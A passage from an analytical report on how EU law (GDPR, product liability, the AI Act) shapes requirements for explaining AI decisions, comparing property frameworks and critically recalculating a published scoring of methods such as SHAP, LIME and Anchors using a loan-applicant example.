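| The person can tell which of her data the company used | completeness |
| It is concise | compactness |
| It is intelligible and easily accessible | covariate complexity, composition |
| It enables her to state her view and contest the decision | context, counterability |

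The words "actually applied" support Fresz and colleagues' emphasis on correctness. In this case, the outcome contradicted the explanation given for it. The Court held that, if the Austrian court confirms the discrepancy, the company must explain why the actual assessment differed from the result with equal weighting. It also held that the company can't use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse for not explaining it. A bank that uses a neural network therefore can't send a vaguer letter than one that uses two coefficients. However, the Court did not mention faithfulness tests or say how closely a surrogate such as LIME's must match the model to count as describing what the company "actually applied".

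The Court seems more willing than Fresz and colleagues to accept counterfactuals. It suggested that the Austrian court could accept information about how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. A single counterfactual would probably still not be enough. The judgment requires that the applicant from the penalized district can tell which data the bank used, and the letter about eight years of employment does not show her that it used her address. A better letter would cover all three inputs, telling her that she would have got the loan with eight years of employment, with an income of €95,000 or with an address elsewhere. This letter would still consist of counterfactuals, so the disagreement is mainly about how many the bank has to provide.

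The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is a little stricter. According to this summary, which does not bind the Court, people must be able to understand both which of their data the company used and how it used them. An attribution would be one way to show this.

The GDPR also requires more than a purely local explanation. The Court linked the right of access to companies' duty to provide general information when they obtain someone's data, and it included how the mechanism works as well as the individual result. The applicant can't demand a full global explanation of the bank's model, but the letter should probably include a sentence about how the bank calculates scores alongside her own numbers.

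The judgment deals with a similar conflict, although it does not discuss confidence estimates. The expert's list of other people's scores contained their personal data, and the company claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company must hand over such information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the applicant may see. It also held that an Austrian rule that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake was incompatible with the GDPR. The same procedure could work for confidence estimates that put other people's privacy at risk. One decision would then need two explanations with different properties, a short one for the applicant and a detailed one that an authority can use to check the first.

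### Product safety and product liability

Product safety law requires a manufacturer to find and reduce a product's risks before selling it. Engineers building a robotic lawnmower with a camera need to know when it recognizes people and when it doesn't. It may stop for 99% of people in a test, but the model could be relying on bright clothing, as the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. The engineers therefore need a global explanation of what the model responds to and local explanations of the failures they observe.

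Correctness and completeness are vital here, because a feature the explanation omits may be the one that causes an accident. Continuity and confidence are also important, since engineers have to judge whether a finding about the test pictures will hold on other lawns. Compactness matters much less than it does for a loan applicant, because engineers have technical training and can spend weeks on the analysis.

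If the same mower injures someone, product liability law generally requires that person to prove that the mower was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A local explanation can help show why the mower did not stop on that occasion, and a global one can help show whether it tends to overlook people in dark clothing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and allows courts to order a manufacturer to present evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, which is hard if it cannot explain its own model.

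Constancy matters because claims can arise up to ten years after a product went on sale, and in some cases later. By then the manufacturer may have updated the model several times, and an explanation of the current version would not show why the old one failed. The manufacturer therefore has to keep either the old version and its input data or the explanation itself. Consilience also matters, because each side can bring an expert whose method favors its case, and the court has to deal with the conflicting results.

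The rejected loan applicant has no claim under this directive, which covers injuries, property damage and data loss but not purely financial losses. A bank's model can therefore fall under one of the four fields but not another, and the properties its explanations need depend on which fields apply.

### Different needs and two common gaps

The property names in the table below come from Fresz and colleagues. The assignments are based on the legal tasks described above, not on Fresz and colleagues' summary.

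| | Directors' duties | Data protection | Product safety | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal task | check advice for plausibility | understand and contest a decision | find risks before sale | establish the cause of harm |
| Main reader | director | person affected | engineer or assessor | court and its experts |
| Coverage | local | local, with an outline of the mechanism | global, plus local for failures | local for the accident, global for the defect |
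| Most important properties | correctness, confidence, coherence, compactness, constancy | correctness, completeness, contrastivity, compactness, counterability | correctness, completeness, continuity, confidence | correctness, confidence, consilience, constancy |

Fresz and colleagues conclude that each field of law requires different properties, and that current methods do not fully provide them. They consider the main shortcomings to be in correctness and confidence estimates.

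The first conclusion means that no single explanation method is "legally compliant" for every purpose. A compact counterfactual may satisfy an applicant but be nearly useless to an engineer. A bank also can't reuse the explanations in its letters to applicants to show that its directors checked the purchase of a loan portfolio.

The second is plausible, since tests of faithfulness can contradict one another. LIME and SHAP programs normally return single numbers without a margin of error, even when random sampling makes them uncertain. But the bank's formula has two coefficients, so a correct explanation is easy to give and needs no margin of error. The shortcomings affect post-hoc explanations of complex models, so they are also a reason to use simpler models where the law demands reliable explanations.

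### From seventeen properties to six

Seventeen properties are a lot to consider for every decision. *XAI Desiderata for Ethical AI* (Němeček, Krutský and colleagues, 2025) reduces them to six and adds a procedure for choosing among them. It aims to help people select explanation methods under the AI Act, which contains its own right to an explanation for certain high-risk systems. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU has postponed the practical effect of this right until December 2027.

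| New property | An explanation should be | Properties it absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | faithful to the model's behavior | correctness, completeness, confidence |
| Robustness | stable under small changes to the input | consistency, continuity |
| Intuitiveness | understandable to laypeople | covariate complexity, compactness, composition |
| Verifiability | comparable with expert knowledge | coherence |
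| Actionability | able to suggest how to change the model or its output | contrastivity, controllability |
| Scalability | practical to compute for large models | computations |

The scheme does not include the remaining five as properties. It treats context as the reader's purpose and leaves coverage for users to assess separately. Němeček and colleagues regard consilience and counterability as matters for the whole system, not the explanation method. They consider constancy irrelevant because people can save any information on a computer.

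A user chooses among the six with a flowchart that has two starting points. One is the area in which an organization uses the AI system, which leads to the system's main impact, such as surveillance or access to resources. The other is the reader, who can be the provider of the model, the organization that deploys it, an auditor or the person affected, and this leads to the reader's purpose. Each path ends at the properties that deserve priority, which always include faithfulness.

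In Němeček and colleagues' example, a school wants to use a camera system to detect cheating in exams. The main impact is surveillance, which makes intuitiveness important because students should be able to understand decisions about them. Robustness and verifiability also matter because the school first wants to compare the system's decisions with its own experience. If the system is an image classifier, the school may have to use saliency maps and should look for the most robust kind. If it can still choose the system, it could ask for one that extracts facial features and classifies those, since counterfactuals work more naturally with such features.

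For the rejected loan applicant, the impact is access to resources, which requires the explanation to be verifiable and actionable. Her purpose, according to the flowchart, is to understand how to change the decision, which requires it to be intuitive and, again, actionable. She should therefore get an explanation that is faithful, verifiable, actionable and intuitive. These four properties are easier to use than a list of seventeen, and more specific, because for an auditor examining the same model, scalability would replace intuitiveness.

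The reduced set of properties can also hide an important omission. The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions is to let people state their view and contest the decision. The flowchart is based on the assumption that the applicant wants to change the outcome, for which counterfactuals are the obvious choice. The letter about eight years of employment would score well on actionability and intuitiveness, and its omission of the 9-point deduction for her district could go unnoticed. A separate completeness score would have revealed the omission, but completeness is now one of three parts of faithfulness.

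Merging confidence into faithfulness has a similar drawback. Němeček and colleagues argue that an explanation with low confidence, or without information about it, is less faithful. But an explanation can be accurate without a margin of error, and one that correctly reports a wide margin can be more useful than one that reports none. Fresz and colleagues had identified correctness and confidence as separate shortcomings, so a governance scheme should probably keep them apart.

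The reason for dropping constancy is also weak. Being able to save an explanation doesn't mean that anyone will, and directors and manufacturers may need a record from the time of the decision. This matters more for an organization that treats the six properties as a full list of its obligations than for choosing a method, which is the flowchart's purpose.

Krutský, Němeček and colleagues presented a second version of the paper, *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, at another workshop in October 2025, keeping the six properties and the flowchart. Both versions conclude from the camera example that non-experts can use the framework. But the researchers worked through that example themselves, so it shows how the procedure works, not whether a school or a bank would arrive at the same properties without their help.

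## Scoring explanation methods against the EU AI Act

Němeček and colleagues' flowchart ends with a short list of properties, and the bank still has to find a method that has them. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) ranked the methods. They rated ten methods on seven properties, decided which properties the AI Act requires, and combined the ratings and requirements into a score between 0 and 1 for each legal duty. SHAP came first for every duty. They published all their ratings, so anyone can recalculate the scores and see how much the ranking depends on the formula.

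### Three duties to explain

The AI Act's most detailed rules apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and a list of sensitive uses (Annex III), one of which is credit scoring. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it, though a bank that builds its own loan model is both.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Who receives the information | Content |
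|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | provider | authorities and assessors | technical documentation of the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability |
| Articles 13–14 | provider | deployer and the people who oversee the system | purpose, capabilities and limits, how to interpret the outputs, measures for human oversight |
| Article 86 | deployer | person affected by a decision | the role of the AI system in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision |

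Article 86 is the closest to the GDPR right that the Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, explanations must be "clear and meaningful". The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right.

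Article 86 of the AI Act matters most where the GDPR right does not apply. The legislature deliberately made it broader than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. Article 86 can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision herself but relies mainly on the model's score. The difference is smaller than it once was, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the GDPR rule also covers a credit score if a lender's later decision depends heavily on it.

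### When the duties apply

All three duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed part of the Act, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

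Articles 11, 13 and 14 are in Chapter III, the part that was postponed. They will apply to Annex III systems such as the bank's from 2 December 2027, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

The position of Article 86 is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement is limited to Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date did not change. Going by the wording, then, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

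Two other provisions make Article 86 hard to use. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk has been postponed. The amended Article 111 also excludes high-risk systems that were in use before Chapter III applies, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exclusion covers every credit model now in use. The rejected applicant still has her right under the GDPR, but she probably can't rely on Article 86 yet. If the bank keeps its model unchanged, she may not be able to rely on it after December 2027 either.

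### Ten methods and seven properties

Sovrano and colleagues started from 30 surveys published since 2022, which together cover more than 100 explanation methods. They focused on methods that work with any type of model and that at least ten of the surveys cite. They left out models that people can understand directly, such as the bank's formula.

Five of the ten methods have already appeared: LIME, SHAP, partial dependence plots (PDP), their counterpart for single cases (ICE), and decision trees used as surrogates. The other five are:

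- RuleFit, which collects if-then rules from many decision trees and combines them with linear terms.
- RuleSHAP, a version of RuleFit that uses SHAP values to select more faithful rules.
- Anchors, which looks for a short rule that is enough to fix the output. For the rejected applicant, it could be "income of at most €60,000 and at most four years of employment", since nobody in that group can score more than 24.
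- CEM, which looks for a minimal set of features whose presence is enough for the output, and a minimal set whose absence is necessary for it.
- DiCE, which generates several different counterfactuals.

The properties come from the clusters of Subhash, Chen and colleagues. Sovrano and colleagues divided three of these clusters (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) into seven sub-properties. They merged the fourth, homogeneity, into faithfulness, arguing that an accurate explanation of a biased model will show the bias. This changes the cluster's purpose, because none of the seven sub-properties would show that a surrogate is less accurate for women than for men.

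The ratings run from 1 (not exhibited) to 5 (fully exhibited):

| Property | Decision tree | RuleFit | RuleSHAP | PDP | ICE | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | CEM | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false positives | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| No false negatives | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Completeness | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Stability | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
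| Adversarial robustness | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Sparsity | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Level of detail | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first three rows belong to faithfulness, the next two to robustness and the last two to complexity. An explanation has no false positives if every feature it includes influences the output, and no false negatives if it includes every feature that does. Completeness, which means covering the model's full rationale, is hard to distinguish from having no false negatives, yet SHAP gets a 5 for one and a 3 for the other. Adversarial robustness means that the explanation is hard to manipulate.

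ChatGPT drafted the ratings. Sovrano and colleagues then checked them against the literature on each method and changed every one. They settled disagreements by rereading the literature together, but did not report how often they disagreed. They did not run the methods on a model, so the ratings are expert judgments, and other experts might have given different ones.

### From legal text to weights

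Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* that the Act sets obligations without concrete technical requirements. It does not mention false positives or sparsity, for example, so someone has to translate its obligations into technical properties. For the scoring, a legal expert among the three authors grouped the provisions into requirements, and the team decided which properties each requirement calls for. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5.

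| | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false positives | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| No false negatives | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness | not required | 0.75 | 1 |
| Stability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparsity | 1 | not required | not required |
| Level of detail | not required | not required | 1 |
| Scope | local | both | global |
| Stage | after a decision | both | before any decision |

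For Articles 13–14, Sovrano and colleagues describe the required completeness only as "reasonable", but their published scores imply a weight of 0.75.

Some of these translations follow closely from the text. For example, Article 86 requires an explanation of the "main elements" of a decision, which is a good reason to require a short explanation rather than a complete one. Others are more debatable, such as counting resistance to manipulation half as much as stability, which has no basis in the wording of Article 86.

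The complexity cluster rewards opposite qualities for different duties. An applicant needs an explanation with few features, while technical documentation needs detail, so the decision tree's detail earns it full marks for complexity under Article 11. Sovrano and colleagues overlook this when they recommend trees and rules for Article 11 as "low-complexity candidates".

The last two rows of the table rule out methods that don't fit a given article of the Act. "Stage" here means whether a method needs an actual decision to explain. In the usual sense, which separates models built to be understandable from methods that explain a model afterwards, all ten methods are post-hoc. The rows exclude PDP from Article 86 because it describes the model as a whole, and they exclude LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE from Article 11 because they explain single outputs.

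Filtering methods by local or global scope is sensible, but it does not change which methods rank highest. Without the filter, the top three methods for Article 86 would be the same, as would those for Article 11. For Articles 13–14 the filter is too weak, because these articles call for both local and global information but a method passes if it offers either. PDP ranks third for them although it cannot explain individual decisions. If the filter required both kinds of information, RuleFit would take third place.

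### The formula

Sovrano and colleagues first compute a score for each cluster. For method *a* and legal provision *r*, the score of cluster *p* is the weighted average of the ratings for the sub-properties *s* that the provision requires:

$$w_p(a,r)=\frac{\sum_{s}\lambda_s\cdot \mathrm{Score}(a,s)}{\sum_{s}\lambda_s}$$

Here λ is the legal weight. The overall score is the plain average over the required clusters, which form the set *R*:

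$$S(a,r)=\frac{1}{|R_r|}\sum_{p\in R_r} w_p(a,r)$$

A method that fails the filter gets 0.

Each rating is first divided by 5. For Article 86, SHAP's two relevant faithfulness ratings are both 5, which gives a cluster score of 1. Its robustness ratings are both 4, which gives 0.8, and its sparsity rating of 3 gives 0.6. The average of the three cluster scores is 0.80.

The results for Anchors are more uneven. Its faithfulness score is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. For robustness, a stability rating of 1 and an adversarial rating of 3 give (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33. It gets full marks for sparsity, and the average is 0.68. The same calculation for all nine admissible methods gives:

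| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ICE | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| RuleFit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
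| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues list only the top three methods and put RuleSHAP third. The list omits CEM and DiCE, which have the same score as RuleSHAP.

Dividing by 5 also gives a method 0.2 for a property it does not exhibit at all. A method with the worst rating on every property would score 0.20, so the scores are not the percentages of "regulatory alignment" that Sovrano and colleagues suggest they are. On a scale that starts at 0, SHAP would get 0.75 and LIME 0.25, and the order would stay the same. Under their rules, a method gets nothing for a required property that its documentation does not mention, which is less than it gets for a property it is known to lack.

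SHAP scores highest on the other two duties, with 0.84 for Articles 13–14 and 0.76 for Article 11. RuleSHAP is second on both, with 0.70 and 0.73, and PDP is third, with 0.65 and 0.70.

### How firm the ranking is

Anchors ranks second for Article 86 even though it has the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues consider mandatory. The formula only gives mandatory properties a larger weight, so a very short rule can make up for being unstable. Legal requirements don't usually allow such trade-offs, and short explanations won't satisfy an applicant who gets a different one each time she asks.

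Setting a minimum score for each mandatory property would produce a different list. If a method needed at least a 3 on all four properties that Article 86 makes mandatory, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would qualify. Anchors, CEM, DiCE, LIME and the decision tree would fail on stability, and RuleFit and ICE would fail on sparsity. Sovrano and colleagues mention minimum thresholds for lawyers and engineers to agree on, but the formula includes none.

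The grouping of properties also affects the Article 86 score, because each cluster counts for a third of it. Sparsity is the only required property in its cluster, so it counts for the full third, while the two faithfulness properties count for a sixth each. "No false positives", one of those two, therefore has half the weight of sparsity, although both are mandatory.

If the five required properties counted individually instead, with the same legal weights, each mandatory property would make up 22% of the score and adversarial robustness 11%. Robustness as a whole would still count for a third, so only some weight would move from sparsity to faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues did not publish this calculation, but it can be done from their tables. SHAP would rise to 0.84 and RuleSHAP to 0.69, while CEM and DiCE would stay at 0.67. Anchors would drop to 0.64 and fall from second place to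 fifth, with the same ratings and the same reading of the law.

Sovrano and colleagues average by cluster so that no cluster dominates just because the literature divides it into more sub-properties. They also say that users can weight the clusters differently. But the AI Act contains no clusters, so a bank that chose Anchors because it ranked second would be following a decision about grouping, not a legal requirement.

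They tested a different choice, the legal weights, by shifting all of them up or down by as much as 0.2 while keeping them between 0 and 1. They report that no ranking changed. However, they report this for each cluster separately and not for the overall score. The shift also altered the faithfulness and complexity scores for Article 86, which the formula allows only if properties that the article does not require received some weight too. With the largest upward shift, these properties have a weight of 0.2, and Anchors again comes fifth overall:

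| Method | Original formula | Properties counted individually | Legal weights raised by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Anchors | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CEM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The scores of the four methods ranked after SHAP are too close to put those methods in order. If Sovrano and colleagues had rated Anchors one point lower on either faithfulness property, it would also have come fifth. SHAP's first place and LIME's last place are much more secure, since they hold in all three versions.

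### Whether SHAP deserves full marks

SHAP's lead depends heavily on its perfect faithfulness score for Article 86. Fresz and colleagues, however, do not think SHAP guarantees correctness, and they consider lack of correctness one of the main shortcomings of current methods. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because "faithful" means something different in each.

Sovrano and colleagues rated the methods relative to each other, for example by placing SHAP above LIME. SHAP's 5 therefore means it is among the most faithful of these ten methods. Fresz and colleagues ask whether a director or an applicant can rely on an explanation, and even the best of the ten methods may not be good enough for that.

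An explanation can also satisfy SHAP's axioms without describing how the model works. Suppose the bank's data include each applicant's age, which the formula ignores, and that age and years of employment always rise together. Knowing an applicant's age then changes her expected score exactly as much as knowing her years of employment. If SHAP uses these expected scores, it splits the −9 for employment equally between the two, giving −4.5 to age. The contributions still add up to −11, and the calculation is exact. But the contribution from age is a false positive, and an applicant who reads the letter would conclude that the bank penalized her for her age.

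The bank could avoid this by treating the features as independent, which would correctly give age a value of 0. But the program would then have to run the model on combinations that do not occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. This is harmless with a linear formula, but a neural network can behave unpredictably on such inputs. Sovrano and colleagues mention that SHAP is sensitive to assumptions about independence and to the choice of comparison group, but they do not lower its two ratings of 5 for either reason.

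Sovrano and colleagues make one explicit reservation, that the top ratings apply only to exact SHAP values. Calculating these for a model with 30 features means evaluating more than a billion feature sets, so banks with large models will often have to use an approximation such as Kernel SHAP. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the explanation less faithful, but their table has no separate row for approximations.

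Under their formula, if approximate SHAP got a 4 instead of a 5 for both properties, its score for Article 86 would fall from 0.80 to 0.73, and it would still come first. With a 3 for both, it would score 0.67 and drop behind Anchors. The more accurate rating depends on the model and on how many feature sets the program samples, so the bank would have to test approximate SHAP on its own system.

### Legal needs outside the three clusters

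Under Article 86, a bank has to explain both what role its AI system played in reaching a decision and what the decision's main elements were. The scores for explanation methods concern only the main elements. To explain the system's role, a bank should tell a loan applicant, for example, whether the system's score alone decided her case or a loan officer could have overruled it. No explanation method can extract this from the model, because it depends on how the bank organizes its work.

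The scoring also leaves out the purpose of the right to explanation. Recital 171 of the Act states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it must enable them to challenge decisions effectively. DiCE could give the applicant from the penalized district the counterfactual about eight years of employment. This counterfactual is short and has no false positives, but it omits the deduction for her address and so gives her no grounds for a challenge. DiCE's lower rating for false negatives only partly reflects this problem.

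The three clusters also cannot capture the duty to keep records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep records, and Hummel and colleagues note that both providers and deployers have to retain logs. SHAP gets the same score whether the bank stores its explanations for ten years or deletes them at once. The seven sub-properties also leave out margins of error, the other main gap that Fresz and colleagues identified.

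Effective human oversight depends heavily on the people involved. Hummel and colleagues study a system that predicts how long patients will remain in intensive care. When the ward is full, coordinators use the predictions to help decide whom to move. Under Article 14, the people operating such a system have to understand what its inputs and outputs mean for their task, and under Article 26 the hospital has to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A faithful explanation can help a coordinator notice that a prediction rests on an outdated measurement, but it can't give her the authority to ignore that prediction. Hummel and colleagues conclude that explanation methods alone cannot fulfil all of the Act's obligations.

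Sovrano and colleagues deliberately limit their study to methods that extract information from a model. They leave out how an organization presents that information, because the law usually does not prescribe it and practice varies between sectors. They designed the framework so that others can add properties, but adding contestability would not help much. If contestability depends on the bank's procedures, all ten methods would get the same rating and their order would not change. If it depends on the explanation, someone would have to test whether applicants can actually find grounds for an objection.

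Sovrano and colleagues define explanations as answers to questions, but their formula scores methods on a single scale without accounting for which question each one answers. An applicant who wants to know how to get the loan has little reason to prefer SHAP to DiCE just because SHAP scores 0.80 and DiCE 0.67.

### What a bank can use

Sovrano and colleagues describe the scores as indicators for choosing promising methods, not as proof of compliance, and as valid only relative to the ten methods they compared. They have not yet tried the framework in a real organization, and they leave case studies with legal and technical experts to future work. A provider that follows the official harmonized standards for high-risk systems is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, while a high score has no such legal effect. Once the missing standards are published, they will matter more to the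 bank than any ranking of methods.

Until then, the table of legal requirements is probably more useful than the scores. It gives lawyers and engineers a common list to argue about, and it separates duties that "the system must be explainable" would combine. The table treats completeness as unnecessary under Article 86. The bank's lawyers might disagree, since the Court of Justice wants people to be able to tell which of their data a company used. They could change that one entry and recalculate the scores. If completeness is mandatory, SHAP still leads with 0.76, and Anchors, RuleSHAP and CEM tie for second.

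The bank should also replace the general ratings with measurements on its own model where it can. It could explain the same hundred applications several times to see whether the results vary, then alter each application slightly to see whether the explanations change sharply. LIME's stability rating of 1 is a good reason to test it this way before using it in letters, but a carefully configured version might be more stable on the bank's data than the rating suggests.

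Sovrano and colleagues recommend combining methods. For decisions about individuals, they would start with a faithful method such as SHAP and add counterfactuals or simple rules for readers who need a shorter explanation. For technical documentation, they would keep the SHAP analysis as evidence and summarize it with a tree or a set of rules. This advice is more robust than the ranking because it does not depend on whether Anchors comes second or fifth.

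## Classifications that start from the law and from lawyers

Sovrano and colleagues began with ten existing explanation methods and asked how well each satisfies the law. Other researchers start from a legal duty or from lawyers' expectations and work out what explanation a system should produce. Their schemes can include information that no method extracts from a model, such as the deadline for an appeal.

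### From a legal rule to a sentence in a letter

*A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2024, first posted online in 2022) classifies the explanations that an organization has to give. Tsakalakis and colleagues developed the typology with Experian UK, a credit reference agency, and the school admissions team of Southampton City Council. They collected requirements from legal rules and from these partners, grouped them, and compared the groups with the research literature. They stopped when another round added, split or merged no dimensions.

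| Dimension | Question | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where does the requirement come from? | law, official guidance, internal policy |
| Timing | Does the explanation come before or after the thing it explains? | ex ante, ex post |
| Autonomy | Does the recipient have to ask for it? | reactive, proactive |
| Trigger | Which event sets it off? | a person's action, data processing, a decision |
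| Content | What must it contain, and who may see it? | minimum content, sensitivity, confidentiality |
| Scope | Can the organization reuse it in other cases? | local, universal |
| Explainability goal | What is it for? | understanding (8 goals), intervening (10 goals) |
| Intended recipient | Who receives it? | people outside or inside the organization |
| Criticality | Is it compulsory? | mandatory, recommended |

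Two pairs of terms are easy to confuse. A "universal" explanation uses the same text in every case, so the address for appeals is universal even though it is unrelated to a model's global behavior. "Ex ante" means before a decision and is unrelated to "ante-hoc" models.

The dimensions also overlap, as Tsakalakis and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an explicit legal duty is mandatory, and an explanation that someone requests is reactive. Søgaard would call this overlap redundant, but it does little harm in a checklist meant to keep people from forgetting a question.

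The checklist is for a "legal engineer", someone with legal training who works with both the compliance team and the programmers. She turns a rule into a system requirement in several steps:

1. She splits the rule into separate requirements. The British version of the GDPR's article on automated decisions yields five, including explaining the decision and telling people how to challenge it.
2. She adds detail from official guidance. The UK's data protection regulator recommends, for instance, recording which alternatives the organization considered.
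3. She classifies each requirement on the nine dimensions. The record of alternatives is for auditors and other staff, and its minimum content includes the drawbacks of each alternative.
4. Programmers turn the minimum content into a query that finds the data in an audit trail, a record of the information, people and steps behind a decision.
5. A program writes the sentences, taking the recipient and the goal into account.

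In a fictional loan case, the letter to the applicant gives three late payments as the reason for the rejection. The version for bank staff adds that his credit score was 715, below the threshold of 750, and that the bank ruled out a loan of up to £10,000 because the amount exceeded a permitted difference of 20%.

An audit trail shows what went into a decision but not necessarily how much each input counted. Tsakalakis and colleagues concede that applicants would probably also need the weights of a machine-learning model's features, which their audit trail could not capture. The trail could supply the data and the score of 16 for the applicant with two years of employment, but the bank would still need SHAP or a similar method to find that her short employment lowered her score by 9 points.

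The second case concerns a process that is only partly automated, so the GDPR's article on automated decisions does not apply. England's School Admissions Code still requires the council to give parents the reason for a refusal and information about appeals. The sample letter tells parents that their son ranked 33rd among children who qualified by distance, and that the school admitted only the first 18. It also lists how many children the school admitted under each of its five criteria. These numbers add up to 185, although the letter gives the school's limit as 175.

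None of the nine dimensions covers whether an explanation is correct, so none would reveal this error. The goal named "accuracy" concerns the input data. Tsakalakis and colleagues do call for ways to check that nobody has tampered with an explanation, but an explanation can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it.

The partners' staff judged the results in two focus groups, which included people who produce explanations or answer the public's requests for information. All of them said the new explanations went further than their existing practice. This shows that the typology is workable, but loan applicants and parents would have been better judges of whether the letters help them. Translating the law into requirements is also still manual, and another legal engineer might derive different ones from the same rule.

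### Ten desiderata in three layers

*How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) covers the question of correctness. It lists five technical and five legal desiderata, or desirable properties, and describes how to use them together.

| Kind | Desideratum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Complexity | how hard the explanation is to understand |
| Technical | Fidelity | how often its predictions match the model's |
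| Technical | Accuracy | how often its predictions match the true outcomes |
| Technical | Robustness | whether similar cases get similar explanations |
| Technical | Homogeneity | whether fidelity is equal for different groups |
| Legal, substantive | Normativity | whether it contains what the applicable laws require |
| Legal, substantive | Purposefulness | whether it serves the aims of those laws |
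| Legal, procedural | Truthfulness | whether the information is accurate and complete |
| Legal, procedural | Intelligibility | whether its language and presentation are clear |
| Legal, procedural | Accessibility | whether people can easily find and obtain it |

The mapping has three layers. In the first, normativity and purposefulness determine what information the law requires and therefore which explanation method to choose. The second layer matches the procedural desiderata with technical ones: truthfulness with fidelity, accuracy, robustness and homogeneity, and intelligibility with complexity. Accessibility has no technical counterpart because it depends on things like the bank's website. In the third layer, the developers compare the finished explanation with the substantive desiderata and start again if it does not meet them.

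The applicant who lost 9 points because of her district shows what the third layer adds. The law is meant to let her contest the decision, so the bank chooses an attribution that reveals the deduction, checks its fidelity and keeps it short. The letter now contains an explanation of how the decision came about, but not what Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues call a justification, which gives reasons why the decision is lawful. Even a perfectly faithful attribution cannot show that the bank is legally allowed to penalize people for where they live.

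The link between truthfulness and accuracy is questionable. Suppose the bank's model misjudges 20 of 100 applicants. A surrogate that copies every decision has 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy, while one that always predicts correctly who will repay has 100% accuracy and 80% fidelity. The second explains the model less well because it departs from the model on the 20 decisions that people have the best reason to contest. Its accuracy also disproves the paper's claim that a post-hoc explanation is always less accurate than the model it explains.

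The list by Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues includes homogeneity, an advantage over the lists by Nauta and colleagues and by Dembinsky and colleagues. But it leaves conflicts between the desiderata, such as between detail and clarity, to be weighed in each case. The paper's diagrams of such trade-offs use randomly assigned values, so they illustrate the idea without testing it on an actual explanation.

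### Nine legal experts judge four explanations

Two of the same researchers led *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), a study of what lawyers think of existing methods. The team contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the team held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. Most of the participants were academics.

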